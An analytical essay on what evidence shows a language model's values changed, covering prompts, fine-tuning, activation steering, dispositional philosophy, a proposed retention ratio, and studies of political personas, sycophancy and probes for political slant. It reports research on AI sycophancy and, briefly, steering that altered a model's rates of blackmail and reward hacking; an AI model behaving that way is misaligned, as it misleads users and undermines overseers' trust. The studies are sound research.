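# Changed outputs and changed dispositions: what it takes to show that a language model's values were altered

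## What it means to say that a model's values changed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The companies that build such models train them to answer questions, decline certain requests and handle contested subjects in particular ways, so a finished model has leanings that its maker chose or at least left in place. A model's values are the pattern of choices and judgments it shows when considerations conflict, such as whether it favours candour over tact or equality over growth. Calling these "values" does not imply that the model has experiences.

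People disagree about whether anyone but a model's maker can change its values. Some companies keep their models closed, so customers send text in and get text back while the model stays on the company's own machines. Others release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Defenders of closed models argue that customers lose little, since a few lines of instruction will steer a closed model towards values other than its provider's. Advocates of open weights answer that steering changes only what the model says and leaves the provider's values in place. The two sides can agree on everything a closed model says when a user tells it to argue as a libertarian, and still disagree about whether its values changed.

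"The model's values changed" can mean two things. An output change is a difference in what a model says under particular instructions, whatever it would do without them. A disposition is what a model tends to do across a range of circumstances, including ones that do not arise. A disposition change is a difference that appears across contexts the intervention did not target and that survives challenge. A record of past answers is not enough to tell which change has happened. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird retell a puzzle of Saul Kripke's about two people who have only ever added numbers below 57 and have always given the same sums. Don is adding. Van follows a rule that matches addition for numbers below 57 but yields 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Although their past answers are identical, if asked for 68 plus 57, Don would answer 125 and Van would answer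 5.

### Weights, prompts and activations

How a model responds to any input depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Fine-tuning is further training that alters a finished model's weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the kind of fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the developer adjusts the weights to make well-rated kinds of response more likely. Customers can also fine-tune a model on their own machines if its weights are open. If the model is closed, they can sometimes buy hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider runs the training on the customer's examples and keeps the weights.

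A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, the deploying business or the user places before a conversation. It does not change the model's weights. It may set a tone, forbid a topic or assign a persona, which is the character a model presents. Training can also produce a persona, and some researchers think of a language model as a system that voices characters. Default behaviour is what a model does when no instruction covers the situation. Steerability is how far, and how predictably, authorised instructions or training can change a model's behaviour.

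A little notation makes the difference between prompting and training exact. Write x for the question, s for the instructions that precede it, y for the answer and θ for the weights. The model is then a probability distribution over answers:

p_θ(y | s, x)

Replacing the prompt s₀ with s₁ changes the model's answer distribution from p_θ(y | s₀, x) to p_θ(y | s₁, x), but the function is the same and only its argument differs. The weights fixed the probability of each answer under s₁ before anyone typed s₁, so the model's dispositions already included its answers under that prompt, just as they include its answers to prompts nobody has written yet. Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ′, which produces a new function that may differ from the old one at any combination of s and x, including combinations the trainer never considered. The new function may also hardly differ outside the training examples,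 so showing that the weights changed doesn't prove that the values did.

Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it turns an input into an answer. They last for one computation, whereas the weights persist. Researchers read them with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property, such as truth or political slant, from activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. However, a probe can succeed by reading something that the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes to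 match.

Activation steering uses the same kind of editing to control a model, adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs to push its behaviour one way. The preprint *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues in which interventions on internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered its rates of blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the marking). Steering changes the function that runs without changing s or the stored θ. Adding a constant direction at one layer on every input is arithmetically the same as changing that layer's constant terms, so permanent steering belongs with fine-tuning rather than with prompting.

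### The model and the deployed system

So far the notation seems to favour the advocates of open weights: a prompt never touches θ, therefore it never touches the model's values. But nobody converses with a bare set of weights. People converse with weights that already have some s in front of them. Fix the instructions at s₁ and write

q(y | x) = p_θ(y | s₁, x)

This q is a system in its own right, with a tendency to respond in a particular way to any question it might be asked. A bank that runs a model with a prompt its customers cannot remove has built something with dispositions, and it is hard to see why these should matter less than those of the weights alone. I think this is the best argument on the other side.

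A reply can be modeled on an example from Handfield and Bird. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to melt down, but a fail-safe mechanism drops boron rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium itself is always disposed to melt down, while the whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not, and both claims are true because they concern different objects.

Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) assumes that exact internal duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. On that assumption, two copies of the same weights have the same dispositions even if one runs behind a libertarian prompt and the other behind none. Lewis also described Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother hurts anyone who bothers him. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. A separate filter on a model's answers is like the brother, because it stops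 the product from ever giving the blocked answer but leaves the weights as disposed as before to produce it. Lewis's assumption has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts Jennifer McKitrick's argument that some dispositions, such as vulnerability and visibility, depend on a thing's surroundings. If she is right, it is even more important to specify which object is meant and in what setting.

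In some products, much of the behavior depends on text outside the model. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. One such agent, in a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, had an initial description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they wanted and used the replies in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for the agent's desire is a written sentence in its files. If so, deleting the sentence would delete the desire without changing the underlying model's weights.

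Experiments can partly settle how much of a system's behaviour comes from the weights and how much from the text. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish the model, defined by its weights, from an instance, which is the weights plus the current text. They had two models reason about uncertain cases, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case they sampled several separate lines of reasoning, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each. About half the variation in answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning came before. Even so, answers given after one line of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another. These were estimates of fact, where a model ought to respond to what it has just read, so the figure of one half should not be applied to moral or political judgments.

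A system prompt can change a deployed system's dispositions but not the model's, so a claim about changed values has to say which of the two it concerns. Defenders of closed models and advocates of open weights can both be right if the first group means the system and the second means the weights.

### Is a prompt a mask?

When advocates of open weights talk about what is "underneath" an instruction, they often mean more than that the model's weights, θ, stay the same. The word suggests that the provider's values are still at work and that the instruction only holds them back. Philosophers have studied this kind of arrangement in simpler objects.

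Lewis, following C. B. Martin, rejected the obvious definition of fragility, that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. In his counterexample, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it the instant anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is fragile until someone strikes it. Philosophers call a disposition finkish when the test that should reveal it makes it vanish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more everyday case, added by Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, in which a fragile glass is packed in protective material such as foam. This glass stays fragile even while someone strikes it, but the packing blocks the process by which the blow would otherwise break it. Johnston called this masking.

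When the comparison is applied to language models, the provider's slant corresponds to the glass's fragility and the prompt to the foam. But philosophers disagree about how to describe even the glass. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not simply to break when struck. Lewis suspected that the choice between these descriptions might be only a matter of bookkeeping, though he added that even someone who speaks of masks will want to say that the object has the longer disposition, which includes the conditions.

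The longer description fits a language model better because the prompt is part of the stimulus. A model always receives x together with a system prompt s, which may be empty, and the weights determine the response in every case. The foam protects the glass from outside and would protect a light bulb equally well, whereas an instruction works only through weights that training has shaped to respond to instructions. A model that answers one way by default and another way on request therefore has one complicated disposition that covers both, and its default answers are no more its real values than the answers it gives on request. The default answers still matter, because many users never give an instruction on the point.

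Masking is still useful as a hypothesis about mechanism. Suppose that under the libertarian prompt a model's activations still encode its default verdict until late in the computation, and the instruction changes only the final wording. That would be close to the case of the packed glass. If the instruction instead changes the verdict from early in the computation, there is no default verdict left to mask. Both mechanisms could produce the same answers, so telling them apart would require probing and editing the activations.

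Fine-tuning could also mask an old tendency, by leaving its mechanism in place and adding something that suppresses it. Handfield and Bird argue that an object with a built-in antidote to a disposition does not have the disposition. In their example, Joon cannot digest lactose, so he adds the enzyme lactase to his milk, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would call him lactose intolerant but permanently protected. By this reasoning, a fine-tune that suppresses a slant from within the weights has removed it. Lewis disagreed. He thought an object might contain both a basis for breaking when struck and a second property that would destroy that basis when struck, and so be disposed both to break and not to break. The difference matters in practice because later training might remove the suppression, and a customer who had been told the slant was gone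 would then see it return.

### Beliefs, desires and values

Theories of belief and desire also help clarify what a change of values would have to involve. On a dispositional theory such as Robert Stalnaker's, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory of this kind narrow when it makes no reference to conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel's wider theory does refer to experience, and under it a system without experience would be at most a borderline believer. On the narrow theories, what a system believes and desires depends on its conduct across actual and possible circumstances, and no particular internal structure is required.

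Interpretationists, among them Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. This formulation comes from Lederman and Mahowald (2024), *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Suppose a model's prompt tells it to favour low taxes. One hypothesis is that the system favours low taxes, and another is that it favours doing what its prompt asks. Both predict the same answer to a question about tax rates. They make different predictions about a spending decision the prompt never mentions, so an interpretationist would use that decision to choose between them.

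Smolin and Wilder tested a version of this idea. They gave language models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases from kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers to estimate its degree of belief about the case as a single number, then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the most capable models, accuracy stayed high even on framings and fields that the researchers had left out when fitting their method. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet. The result shows that a coherent state behind many answers can be measured from outside the model. The study concerned beliefs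 about facts, and an equivalent study of values would need cases in which considerations conflict.

Representationalists want evidence from inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein list conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including that an internal state carries information about the world and helps cause behaviour. They find strong evidence that language models meet these conditions, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals, the question that bears more directly on values. Zare applies a stricter list from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, which requires a representation of belief to be accurate, coherent under rewording, uniform across subjects and in use. Zare notes that accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, since no fact makes an emotion correct in the way a fact makes a belief true, and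 values raise a similar difficulty.

Some people object to describing language models as having values at all. Lederman and Mahowald also develop, as a rival to the interpretationist account, the view that language models are cultural technologies like libraries or printing presses, which transmit text and have no beliefs or desires. Someone who holds this view can still speak of a model's dispositions, just as a visitor can measure whether a library's stock leans one way even though the library has no opinions.

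### Four tests

The most direct test of a disposition is whether it appears across many contexts. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way when it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Their proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody knows how to count or weight the cases. People who test language models face the same problem, because they choose the contexts and their choice can determine the result. A useful set of contexts includes tasks in which the value matters but the question does not name it.

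Robustness to challenge is the degree to which a model keeps its new answer when a user argues back, asks it to reconsider or changes the incentives. Zare argues that approved outputs alone cannot establish alignment, which also requires dispositions that stay stable under perturbation and changing incentives. But stubbornness is not good in itself, so the fair comparison is between how readily the changed model gives up its new answer and how readily the original model gave up its original answer under the same pressure.

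Internal representation matters because, as Zare observes, different internal organisations can produce the same output. A tester checks whether a probe can detect the new judgment in the activations, and whether editing what the probe found changes the answer. Without the second step, a successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information.

The remaining test is whether the change persists after the instruction is removed or training continues. If a prompt caused the change, restoring s₀ while leaving θ unchanged necessarily brings back the old distribution, provided the conversation is new. Earlier answers left in the conversation are still part of the input and may continue to influence later ones. For a change made by fine-tuning, only further training will show whether it persists. Researchers who implant false beliefs in models have developed overlapping criteria, which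 they call belief depth.

A good enough prompt alone can make a deployed system pass the tests of breadth and robustness, but it cannot persistently change the model.

### The retention ratio

One number can express how far a change carries beyond the place where someone made it. Let Δ be the change in the rate of some answer between the original and the altered version. The retention ratio is the shift measured in an untargeted context divided by the shift in the context where the change was made:

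R = Δ(untargeted) / Δ(targeted)

A ratio of 1 means the whole shift carried over to the untargeted behaviour, 0 means none of it did, and a negative ratio means that behaviour moved in the opposite direction.

In a hypothetical example, a firm runs a budgeting assistant on a language model and wants the assistant to agree that the highest earners should pay more income tax. The firm first adds a sentence to the system prompt, then later deletes it and fine-tunes the model on conversations from the app. Each time, it collects 1,000 answers in four contexts. In one of these, a budget task, the question does not mention tax, and choosing the draft with the higher top tax rate counts as agreement.

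| Context (all figures invented) | Original | Prompted | Ratio | Fine-tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question in the app (targeted) | 40% | 90% | | 80% | |
| Choice between two draft budgets in the app | 50% | 60% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| Direct question in the app after three rounds of counterargument | 35% | 50% | 0.30 | 59% | 0.60 |
| Direct question in a new conversation with no system prompt | 42% | 42% | 0 | 78% | 0.90 |

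The prompt looks like the stronger intervention on the direct question, with a shift of 50 points against 40 for the fine-tune, but less of its effect carries over to the budget task. There the prompt raises agreement by only 10 points, or 0.20 of its original shift (10/50), while the fine-tune produces a shift of 30 points, or 0.75 (30/40). The last row shows zero because the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. This counts against a claim about the model, but is irrelevant to customers who only use the app.

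Different invented numbers would reverse the conclusion. If the firm had told the model to apply its view of taxation to all its advice, the budget figure might have reached 90%, for a ratio of 0.80, and the deployed system would have behaved differently well beyond the direct question. If the fine-tune had moved the budget task only to 54%, the ratio would have been 0.10, and the model's values would hardly have changed even though its weights had. Further training can also undo a fine-tune. If a later round of training on cookery questions brought agreement on the direct question down to 46%, only 6 of the original 40 points would remain, a ratio of 0.15.

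The ratio is unreliable when it is based on too few answers. With 100 answers per context instead of 1,000, a rise from 50% to 60% would be only about one and a half times its standard error, too little to distinguish from chance. The ratio is also unstable when the targeted shift is small, because its denominator is then close to zero. If the original model already agrees 95% of the time in a context, agreement there can barely rise, so the ratio will be low however thorough the change. The ratio also does not measure changes in internal representation. To detect those, a tester has to compare probe readings and the effects of editing activations before and after the intervention.

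## Political personas in system prompts

The budgeting example used invented figures, but researchers have run similar experiments on real models, with political questionnaires in place of tax advice. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models over two days in May 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They wrote twelve personas, covering the economic left, the economic right, social libertarianism and social authoritarianism at three strengths each. Each persona was 70 to 250 words long, addressed the model as "you" and replaced the default system prompt. The most extreme left-wing persona treated all wealth as structural theft. A thirteenth condition, the baseline, had no persona.

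Under each condition, the models answered 70 items by picking one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With ten repeats, this gave 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers. The researchers converted the answers into positions from 0 to 100 on four axes and focused on two of them, an economic axis from market to left and a society axis from tradition to progress.

The persona accounted for about 88% of the variance in these positions (the average squared distance from the mean) on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis. The model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Another 8% and 5% came from the interaction between the two, which measures how differently the models respond to the same persona. Knowing the system prompt of one of these products therefore helps far more in predicting its questionnaire answers than knowing which company made it.

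### Distance, direction and saturation

A conventional political audit gives each model a single point on a political map. Bućan and colleagues also calculated each model's dispersion, the average distance between its baseline position and its positions under the twelve personas:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₂) / 12

Each d is the straight-line distance between the baseline and the model's average position under one persona, on the map formed by the economic and society axes. Kimi K2 had the highest dispersion, 33.3 points, and DeepSeek the lowest, 24.0. The margins of error overlap so much that the researchers only claim that the models fall into two groups, with Kimi, Qwen and GPT-5 moving about 20% further than the other four.

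Dispersion counts both shifts from neutral to an opinion and changes to an existing opinion. Only the latter look like the replacement of one set of political judgments by another. With no persona, Qwen chose the neutral label 81.6% of the time and Gemini only 6.4%, so a persona that moves Qwen is largely turning neutral answers into opinions, while one that moves Gemini has to change answers that already took a side.

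Whether the models seem easier to push left or right depends on how the shift is measured. The most extreme right-wing persona moved them 52 points on average and the most extreme left-wing persona moved them 38, so by distance moved they seem easier to push right. But they ended up 7.9 points from the left-hand end of the economic axis under the left-wing persona and 11.5 points from the right-hand end under the right-wing one, so by final position they seem easier to push left. Bućan and colleagues call the first measure displacement and the second proximity, and explain the conflict by where the models start. For example, suppose a model starts at 65 on a scale from 0 (fully right) to 100 (fully left). A left-wing persona that takes it to 92 moves it 27 points and leaves it 8 points from the left-hand end, while a right-wing persona that takes it to 12 moves it 53 points but leaves it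 12 points from the right-hand end. Six of the seven models start on the left of the economic axis, and all seven start on the progressive side of the society axis.

The starting point doesn't explain everything, however. On a third axis, from authority to liberty, the models began near the middle, at about 56. The most extreme authoritarian persona moved them 50 points towards authority, about nine-tenths of the distance available, while its libertarian counterpart moved them 29 points towards liberty, about two-thirds. Bućan and colleagues stress that every persona moved the models in the expected direction, so they treat this as a difference in how far the models moved, not in whether they complied. The difference could come from the persona texts as easily as from the models, since two texts labelled "extreme" may not be equally extreme.

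Stronger wording did not always produce a larger shift. On the economic axis, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers under the strongest left-wing persona than under the middle version. Bućan and colleagues call this saturation and argue that it is evidence against the models simply echoing the prompt, since an echo should get stronger as the wording does. They add that the pattern does not identify a cause. It might come from a limit that training set on extreme answers, or from the questionnaire. A revolutionary persona could well reject an item about regulating markets that a moderate social democrat would accept, and would then be scored as less left-wing.

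The models also became more alike as the personas became more extreme. For each persona, the researchers measured how far each model's 70 answers had moved and compared these shifts across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.34 to 0.46 for the mildest personas and 0.66 to 0.81 for the most extreme. A hardline authoritarian persona therefore shifted answers in much the same way in models from seven different companies. Overlapping training text or similar training in following instructions could explain this. The researchers had no access to the models' internal workings, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

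### How the same models give opposite results

An earlier study seems to contradict all this. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political questionnaires to 26 models. On one of them, the Political Compass, 96.3% of the models' placements fell in the libertarian-left quarter. To check whether the phrasing of the request mattered, the researchers tested seven models with ten differently worded introductions to the questionnaires. Differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variance on all five axes listed in the paper. On one economic axis, they accounted for 98.1%, while the wording accounted for 0.4%.

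Both results can be true of the same models. In the invented table below, Model A scores 62 and Model B scores 54 on an economic axis where 100 is fully left. One wording of the instructions adds a point to every score, and another subtracts one. A left-wing persona adds 30 points, and a right-wing persona subtracts 30.

| Condition (all figures invented) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, first wording | 63 | 55 |
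| No persona, second wording | 61 | 53 |
| Left-wing persona, first wording | 93 | 85 |
| Right-wing persona, first wording | 33 | 25 |

The top two rows represent a study that varies only the wording. The four scores average 58. Each model's average is 4 points from this overall average, so the squared distances due to the model add up to 4 × 4² = 64. Each wording's average is 1 point from it, which gives 4 × 1² = 4. The model's share of the total is 64/68, or 94%.

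The bottom two rows represent a study that varies only the persona. The scores average 59, and each model's average is again 4 points from that, so the model contributes 64 as before. Each persona's average is 30 points from 59, so the persona contributes 4 × 30² = 3,600. The persona's share is 3,600/3,664, or 98%, and the model's share has fallen below 2%.

The models are the same in both calculations, 8 points apart. Their share falls sharply in the second study because it compares that gap with the much larger effect of the personas. If the personas had moved each model only 4 points either way, persona and model would each have had a 50% share.

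Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share of the variance is high "partly by construction", because they designed the personas to span the ideological range. They deny that this explains the model's low share, arguing that models with rigid safeguards could have ignored the personas, and differences between models would then have explained a substantial part of the variance. They are right that this could have happened, and the fact that it didn't is good evidence that these products are steerable. But when personas move the models a long way, as in the table, the model's share is small mainly because the movement is large.

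None of these percentages can show whether a model's values changed. Both studies change the prompts and leave every model's weights alone, so the share of variance depends on which prompts the researchers chose to compare. The experiment by Bućan and colleagues does show a large change in outputs. It also shows that a system with a permanent persona would answer political questionnaires differently. But the questionnaire items cover the same subjects that the persona texts describe, so they are equivalent to the direct question in the budgeting app. The answers provide the denominator of a retention ratio, but the experiment doesn't measure the numerator.

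The weights also still limit what a prompt can do. In two follow-up experiments, the researchers wrote personas that combined positions on two axes, such as an authoritarian left-winger or a libertarian right-winger, and measured how much of the political map each model's four positions enclosed. The figure never exceeded 39%, and for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini it was between 11% and 15%. Almost all the models came closer to familiar combinations, such as left with progressive, than to unfamiliar ones, such as left with traditional. The questionnaire could account for some of this, because single items count towards several axes. The researchers point out that if the limit does come from the models, a system prompt can move the starting position, but removing the limit would take further training or direct intervention on the activations.

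### What personas left alone

One test of a disposition is how well it holds up when a user challenges it. Many language models are prone to sycophancy, shifting their answers towards the user's views. One might expect a persona to interfere with this, since someone who had become a committed conservative would presumably be harder for a progressive to persuade and easier for another conservative.

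Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested for such an effect. They prepared 450 short reports of events, each with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning view, and asked models to comment in up to 200 words. The prompt included a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion from the user, both, or neither. A panel of three language models, two of which were also among the models tested, scored each comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The researchers repeated the whole procedure on five of the models with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt.

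The persona explained between 11.2% and 24.9% of the variance in a comment's position, but only between 0.1% and 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's identity or opinion shifted that position. The persona therefore changed the model's starting position but had almost no effect on how much the user swayed it. The analysis measures the size of each shift but not its direction, so it could miss a persona that made the model resist opponents and yield to allies to the same degree.

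The persona also accounts for far less of the variance in stance than the 88% and 93% that Bućan and colleagues found. Most of the remaining variance, 58% to 66% of the total, came from differences between individual events. Scores that combine many questionnaire items average out such differences. Free comment on a news report also leaves more room for a balanced answer than a choice among five labels.

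Fu and colleagues found that, without any persona, the models that moved most in response to a description of the user tended to move least in response to a stated opinion (rank correlation of −0.76 across 13 models). When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right. A tester who only argues with a model could conclude that it is robust and miss how much it adapts to the user. The scores are approximate, since the panel's average ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) in a check of 100 responses.

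A model's baseline political position also shifts with the conversation. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, use the term "ideological mimicry" for shifts towards whatever political position an interaction signals. They asked ten models about contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in loaded vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Questions with a politically slanted premise had a larger average effect, 1.14 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.74 for vocabulary. However, the opposing premises were separate claims, so the models may partly have been responding to their content. The effects also appeared when models answered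 in their own words.

The same sensitivity affects audits that use no persona. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six leading models all leaned left by default on three standard questionnaires. Their answers shifted substantially when the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican, even though the questions stayed the same. A model's "original" position is therefore the position it takes towards one kind of questioner. Measuring how far an intervention moved a model requires keeping both the questioner and the questions constant.

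Personas can also change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), which studied personality rather than politics, gave twelve models standard personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks adapted from psychology. The sycophancy task tested whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a conflicting opinion from the user. A prompt that told models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but its effect on sycophancy was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The two coefficients are on different scales, so dividing one by the other would not give a retention ratio, but a low ratio would express the same kind of contrast.

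Han and colleagues expected agreeable models to be sycophantic because agreeable humans tend to conform, but a model might be agreeable in some other way that the task doesn't detect. Their wider results give this objection some support. Only about 24% of the links they tested between reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, where chance would give 50%. Either the self-reports are only weakly related to behaviour, or the human pattern is the wrong guide to which behaviour they should predict. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time, so the gap may be narrower in more capable models.

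Political studies suggest the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models label 1,063 news articles on a scale from far left to far right. A model's own questionnaire position did not significantly predict its labelling errors. With only 26 models, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, and one test came fairly close to significance (p = 0.066). Labelling is also a poor test of values, since a person with strong convictions can still recognise a partisan article. Asking a model to choose between two draft budgets would be a better test, because there is no correct answer and the persona's politics should determine the choice.

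Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave models political personas for two practical tasks, detecting hate speech and classifying the sentiment of texts about particular topics. The personas changed the results, but in hate-speech detection their effects were modest compared with those of the model's size and the group that the speech targeted. The researchers could not predict the changes from the persona's political position.

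Prompts can also change aspects of a model's output that they don't mention. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) studied requests to rewrite texts, for example to change their reading difficulty or formality. Every model they tested had severe side effects, changing qualities of the text that the request didn't cover. More detailed instructions brought only minor improvements. Bućan and colleagues saw something similar in politics. Four of their combined personas took positions on economics and government but did not mention tradition or progress. The models' positions on the society axis still varied by 32 to 62 points across these personas, and the authoritarian right-wing persona moved every model to the traditional side.

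The movement on the society axis is a side effect for a customer who wanted to change only economic views, but for someone asking whether a deployed system's dispositions changed, it is evidence that the change extends beyond the words of the prompt. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some items count towards several axes, so an answer about economics or government can also move the society score. A ratio calculated from these figures would probably overstate how far the persona's influence spread.

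### The unreliability of political questionnaires

Much of the evidence so far comes from political questionnaires, and a persistent objection is that they do not measure a stable property of a language model. Röttger and colleagues raised it in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which showed that small paraphrases and restrictions on the form of the answer could change a model's political score. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an older model, gave opposite responses to two items about government assistance from different surveys. If a model's answers to two items on the same subject conflict, a change in its political score might reflect the items more than the model.

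Debevc and colleagues took the objection further by testing eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the Political Compass in 14 languages. They sampled 300 configurations that varied features such as the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but language, instructions and answer format all significantly affected the result. Asking a model to reason in free text before choosing an answer also moved its position.

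They also reconstructed the questionnaire's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Of the 62 items, 18 affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other moves the score, which runs from −10 to +10, by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item and 0.47 for a social item. Random answers average out near the centre of the map, so a weak model whose answers barely depend on the questions can appear moderate. Sakhawat and colleagues also question what the axes measure. Across their models, the Political Compass's social axis correlated strongly with another questionnaire's measure of cultural progressivism (0.72) but hardly at all with its measure of authority (0.03).

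Bućan and colleagues accept much of this criticism but reply that their conclusions do not depend on a model's true political position. They compare a model with itself on the same questionnaire, so an error that adds 5 points to every score disappears when they subtract the baseline. They also checked whether a long system prompt would move a model regardless of its content. A politically neutral persona, matched in length to the most extreme ones, moved DeepSeek by 3.9 points, while the four most extreme political personas moved it by 37.8 on average.

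The reply works only for errors that stay the same across personas, because an error that changes with the persona does not cancel. For instance, if a hardline persona made a model more inclined to agree with any statement, the questionnaire would count part of that habit as ideology. Bućan and colleagues did not reword their items and used one text for each persona. They also note that forcing a choice among five labels may exaggerate movement by leaving no room for mixed views.

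Differences between prompts have misled researchers elsewhere. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They compared answers under left-wing and right-wing system prompts, which is also a relative measure. Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few answers. When the researchers instead put political questions with sample answers in the user's message, larger and newer models shifted much more. They then inverted the test questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, and most models shifted in unexpected ways. The researchers suspect the models had met similar questions in training and were partly responding to the format.

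These system-prompt results conflict with those of Bućan and colleagues, whose personas produced large shifts in every model. Their personas were fuller, which may explain some of the difference, although Bianchi and colleagues saw little improvement when they added stated positions on nine topics. The choice of models probably explains more, since many of the models Bianchi and colleagues tested were small or old, and the two GPT-5 versions they tested did shift. Large relative shifts therefore seem real for recent commercial models given elaborate personas, but their exact size is specific to one questionnaire and one way of asking.

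The same caution applies to training. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that fine-tuning could significantly change a model's score, but that politically rich training data did not shift scores differently from neutral data. A company that fine-tuned a model on conservative essays and saw its score move right could not attribute the change to the essays unless it also fine-tuned another copy on a neutral subject, such as cookery, and found that the score did not move.

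## Political slant inside the model

Activations are a useful second source of evidence because a model's answers to a political questionnaire can shift when its political judgment has not changed. But activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so researchers first have to find out which numbers represent political slant.

### Training a probe for slant

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of political perspective in three small open-weight models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b). For examples with known political positions, they used the members of the 116th Congress and the president, 552 American politicians in all. Political scientists use voting records to give each politician a DW-NOMINATE score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

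For each politician, the researchers asked the model to generate a statement by that person and supplied the start of the reply, up to the words "said that". They then recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needed 1,024 separate probes. Each probe predicts a politician's score ŷ from the head's activations a:

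ŷ = w · a

The probe multiplies each number in a by its coefficient in w and adds the results. To choose w, the researchers minimised the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the probe less likely to overfit to individual politicians. They trained each probe on half the politicians, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

The best single head in each model predicted the order of the unseen politicians with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians and retrained the probes, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the method does not find a pattern in arbitrary labels. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall, which suggests that the information is encoded linearly in the activations.

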